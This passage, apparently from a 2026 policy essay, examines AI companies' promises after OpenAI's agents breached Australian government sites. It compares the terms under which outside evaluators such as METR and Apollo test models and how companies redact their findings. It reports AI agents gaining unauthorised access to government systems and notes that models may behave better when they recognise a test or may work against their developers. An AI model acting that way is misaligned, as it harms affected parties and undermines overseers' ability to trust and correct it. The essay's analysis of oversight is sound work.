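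Kwon promised that OpenAI would immediately notify anyone its models had breached, keep them informed, search its agents' test records back to November 2025 for other breaches, and monitor new models more closely during training. According to *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a website that follows such incidents, OpenAI had since notified Australia about a sixth government site and put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day. The notice suggests that the search was genuine, because a company that only wanted the story to end would have had little reason to find a sixth site. But with a parliamentary inquiry under way, being caught hiding another breach would have done OpenAI far more harm than admitting it.

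At the same hearing, Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, said that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had nothing to report, so this commitment was not tested.

OpenAI also promised a taskforce of outside Australian experts, who are due to propose better rules for reporting such incidents before the end of 2026. Anyone will be able to see in January whether they did. The promise to notify people immediately is harder to check, because OpenAI may be the only party that knows a breach has happened. The promised extra monitoring during training is also hard to check, because it takes place entirely inside the company. Outsiders would need the same access as OpenAI's staff to check promises like these.

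### Letting evaluators in

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the breach arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company is still training or using internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model is running. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

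In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access, so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. On September 12 Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI. At the end of the month several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

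In negotiations, both companies offered evaluators less freedom than their announcements had suggested. On October 13 Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the talks, that until at least October 5 both had wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies feared that evaluators would expose trade secrets or pass them to rivals. They had discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone from evaluating two companies at once. Yet Reuters had also seen a contract that let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. The contract stated that some AI companies were already using it, so the two companies could have allowed outside evaluation without strict control.

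Anthropic replied that the evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secrets from reports, not to approve whole reports.

Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Six METR staff now had desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic could not veto their reports. One of Reuters' sources thought the talks with some evaluators had already progressed by October 8, so the article may not have caused the change. But Anthropic had answered Reuters' questions before the article appeared, so it knew its earlier position was about to become public. It is impossible to tell from the timing whether the talks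 or the expected publicity mattered more.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organisations. Apollo Research and METR would look for signs that its models were working against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The main terms differ a good deal:

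| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and monitoring data, and approved staff | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased one, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |
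| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | That Anthropic removed material, and whether the conclusions depended on it | How removals affect its conclusions, and when OpenAI refuses to confirm what staff said | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how its restrictions affected the conclusions |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it hopes for broader access in early 2027. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, and the committee will receive Transluce's full findings.

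If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts an Apollo evaluator, Apollo's agreement requires it to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another term that stops Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under such rules, a worried reviewer in the Tumbler Ridge case could have told an evaluator that the leaders had overruled the staff, but the evaluator could not have published this without OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof.

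NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that the company expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they could ask to speak to more employees.

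Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI described them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. A company that makes a strong promise and a weak one, then reports only on the weak one, has not openly broken its word, but the strong promise has begun to disappear, as the emissions targets did. OpenAI may yet widen the access, and the early 2027 round will be a fair time to judge. So far, Anthropic has come closer to what it promised in September.

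### What the first evaluations showed

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also ended with few important removals.

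Anthropic had no veto under the new terms, yet it removed far more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", much the same reason it had given for limiting Fable 5.

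The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. The October reviewers read only Anthropic's internal Risk Report, which contained little that the company needed to hide. The November team saw far more, so there was more to redact. Readers learned more from the heavily redacted assessment, because METR could list what it had been unable to discuss and state which conclusions depended on it. But they had to trust METR's judgement, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

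The new access also produced a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without outsiders who had seen the private version of the report, the public would have had only Anthropic's view. Anthropic still decides how to respond, so the review checks its account of the risk more than its conduct.

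METR's independence is also open to question. Gyges (2026) answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, before the team had started. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would force many METR staff to stand aside. METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence and threshold, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it, but friends can also influence which questions an evaluator thinks of asking.

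Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Bank examiners get their authority from the law, while METR gets its authority from Anthropic, which can take it away. If evaluators are about to publish something that would lose a company $100 million in business, and expelling them would cost it only $30 million in bad publicity, a company that cares only about profit will expel them. But if their contract lets them publish whatever they have found when their access ends, expelling them will not keep the findings secret. Such a contract would do more to make the promise last than another month of access.

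### What breaking a promise costs

Companies can withdraw most of these promises with few consequences. A California law that took effect in January 2026 adds some pressure by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and letting the state fine them up to $1 million each time they break it. They may change the framework if they publish the new version with their reasons. The law makes written promises more serious, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less and to state goals instead of rules, because goals are harder to break. A $1 million fine is also tiny for a company valued at hundreds of billions. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, investors might sue if it misled them about its safety practices, and such a claim could be much larger.

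The White House accord also gives companies a lot of discretion. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its November agreements meet its commitments under the accord, although Transluce's pilot will last only six weeks and Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's claim is plausible. If OpenAI is right, a company can keep the promise while letting outsiders see little, and critics will find it hard to show that anyone has broken it.
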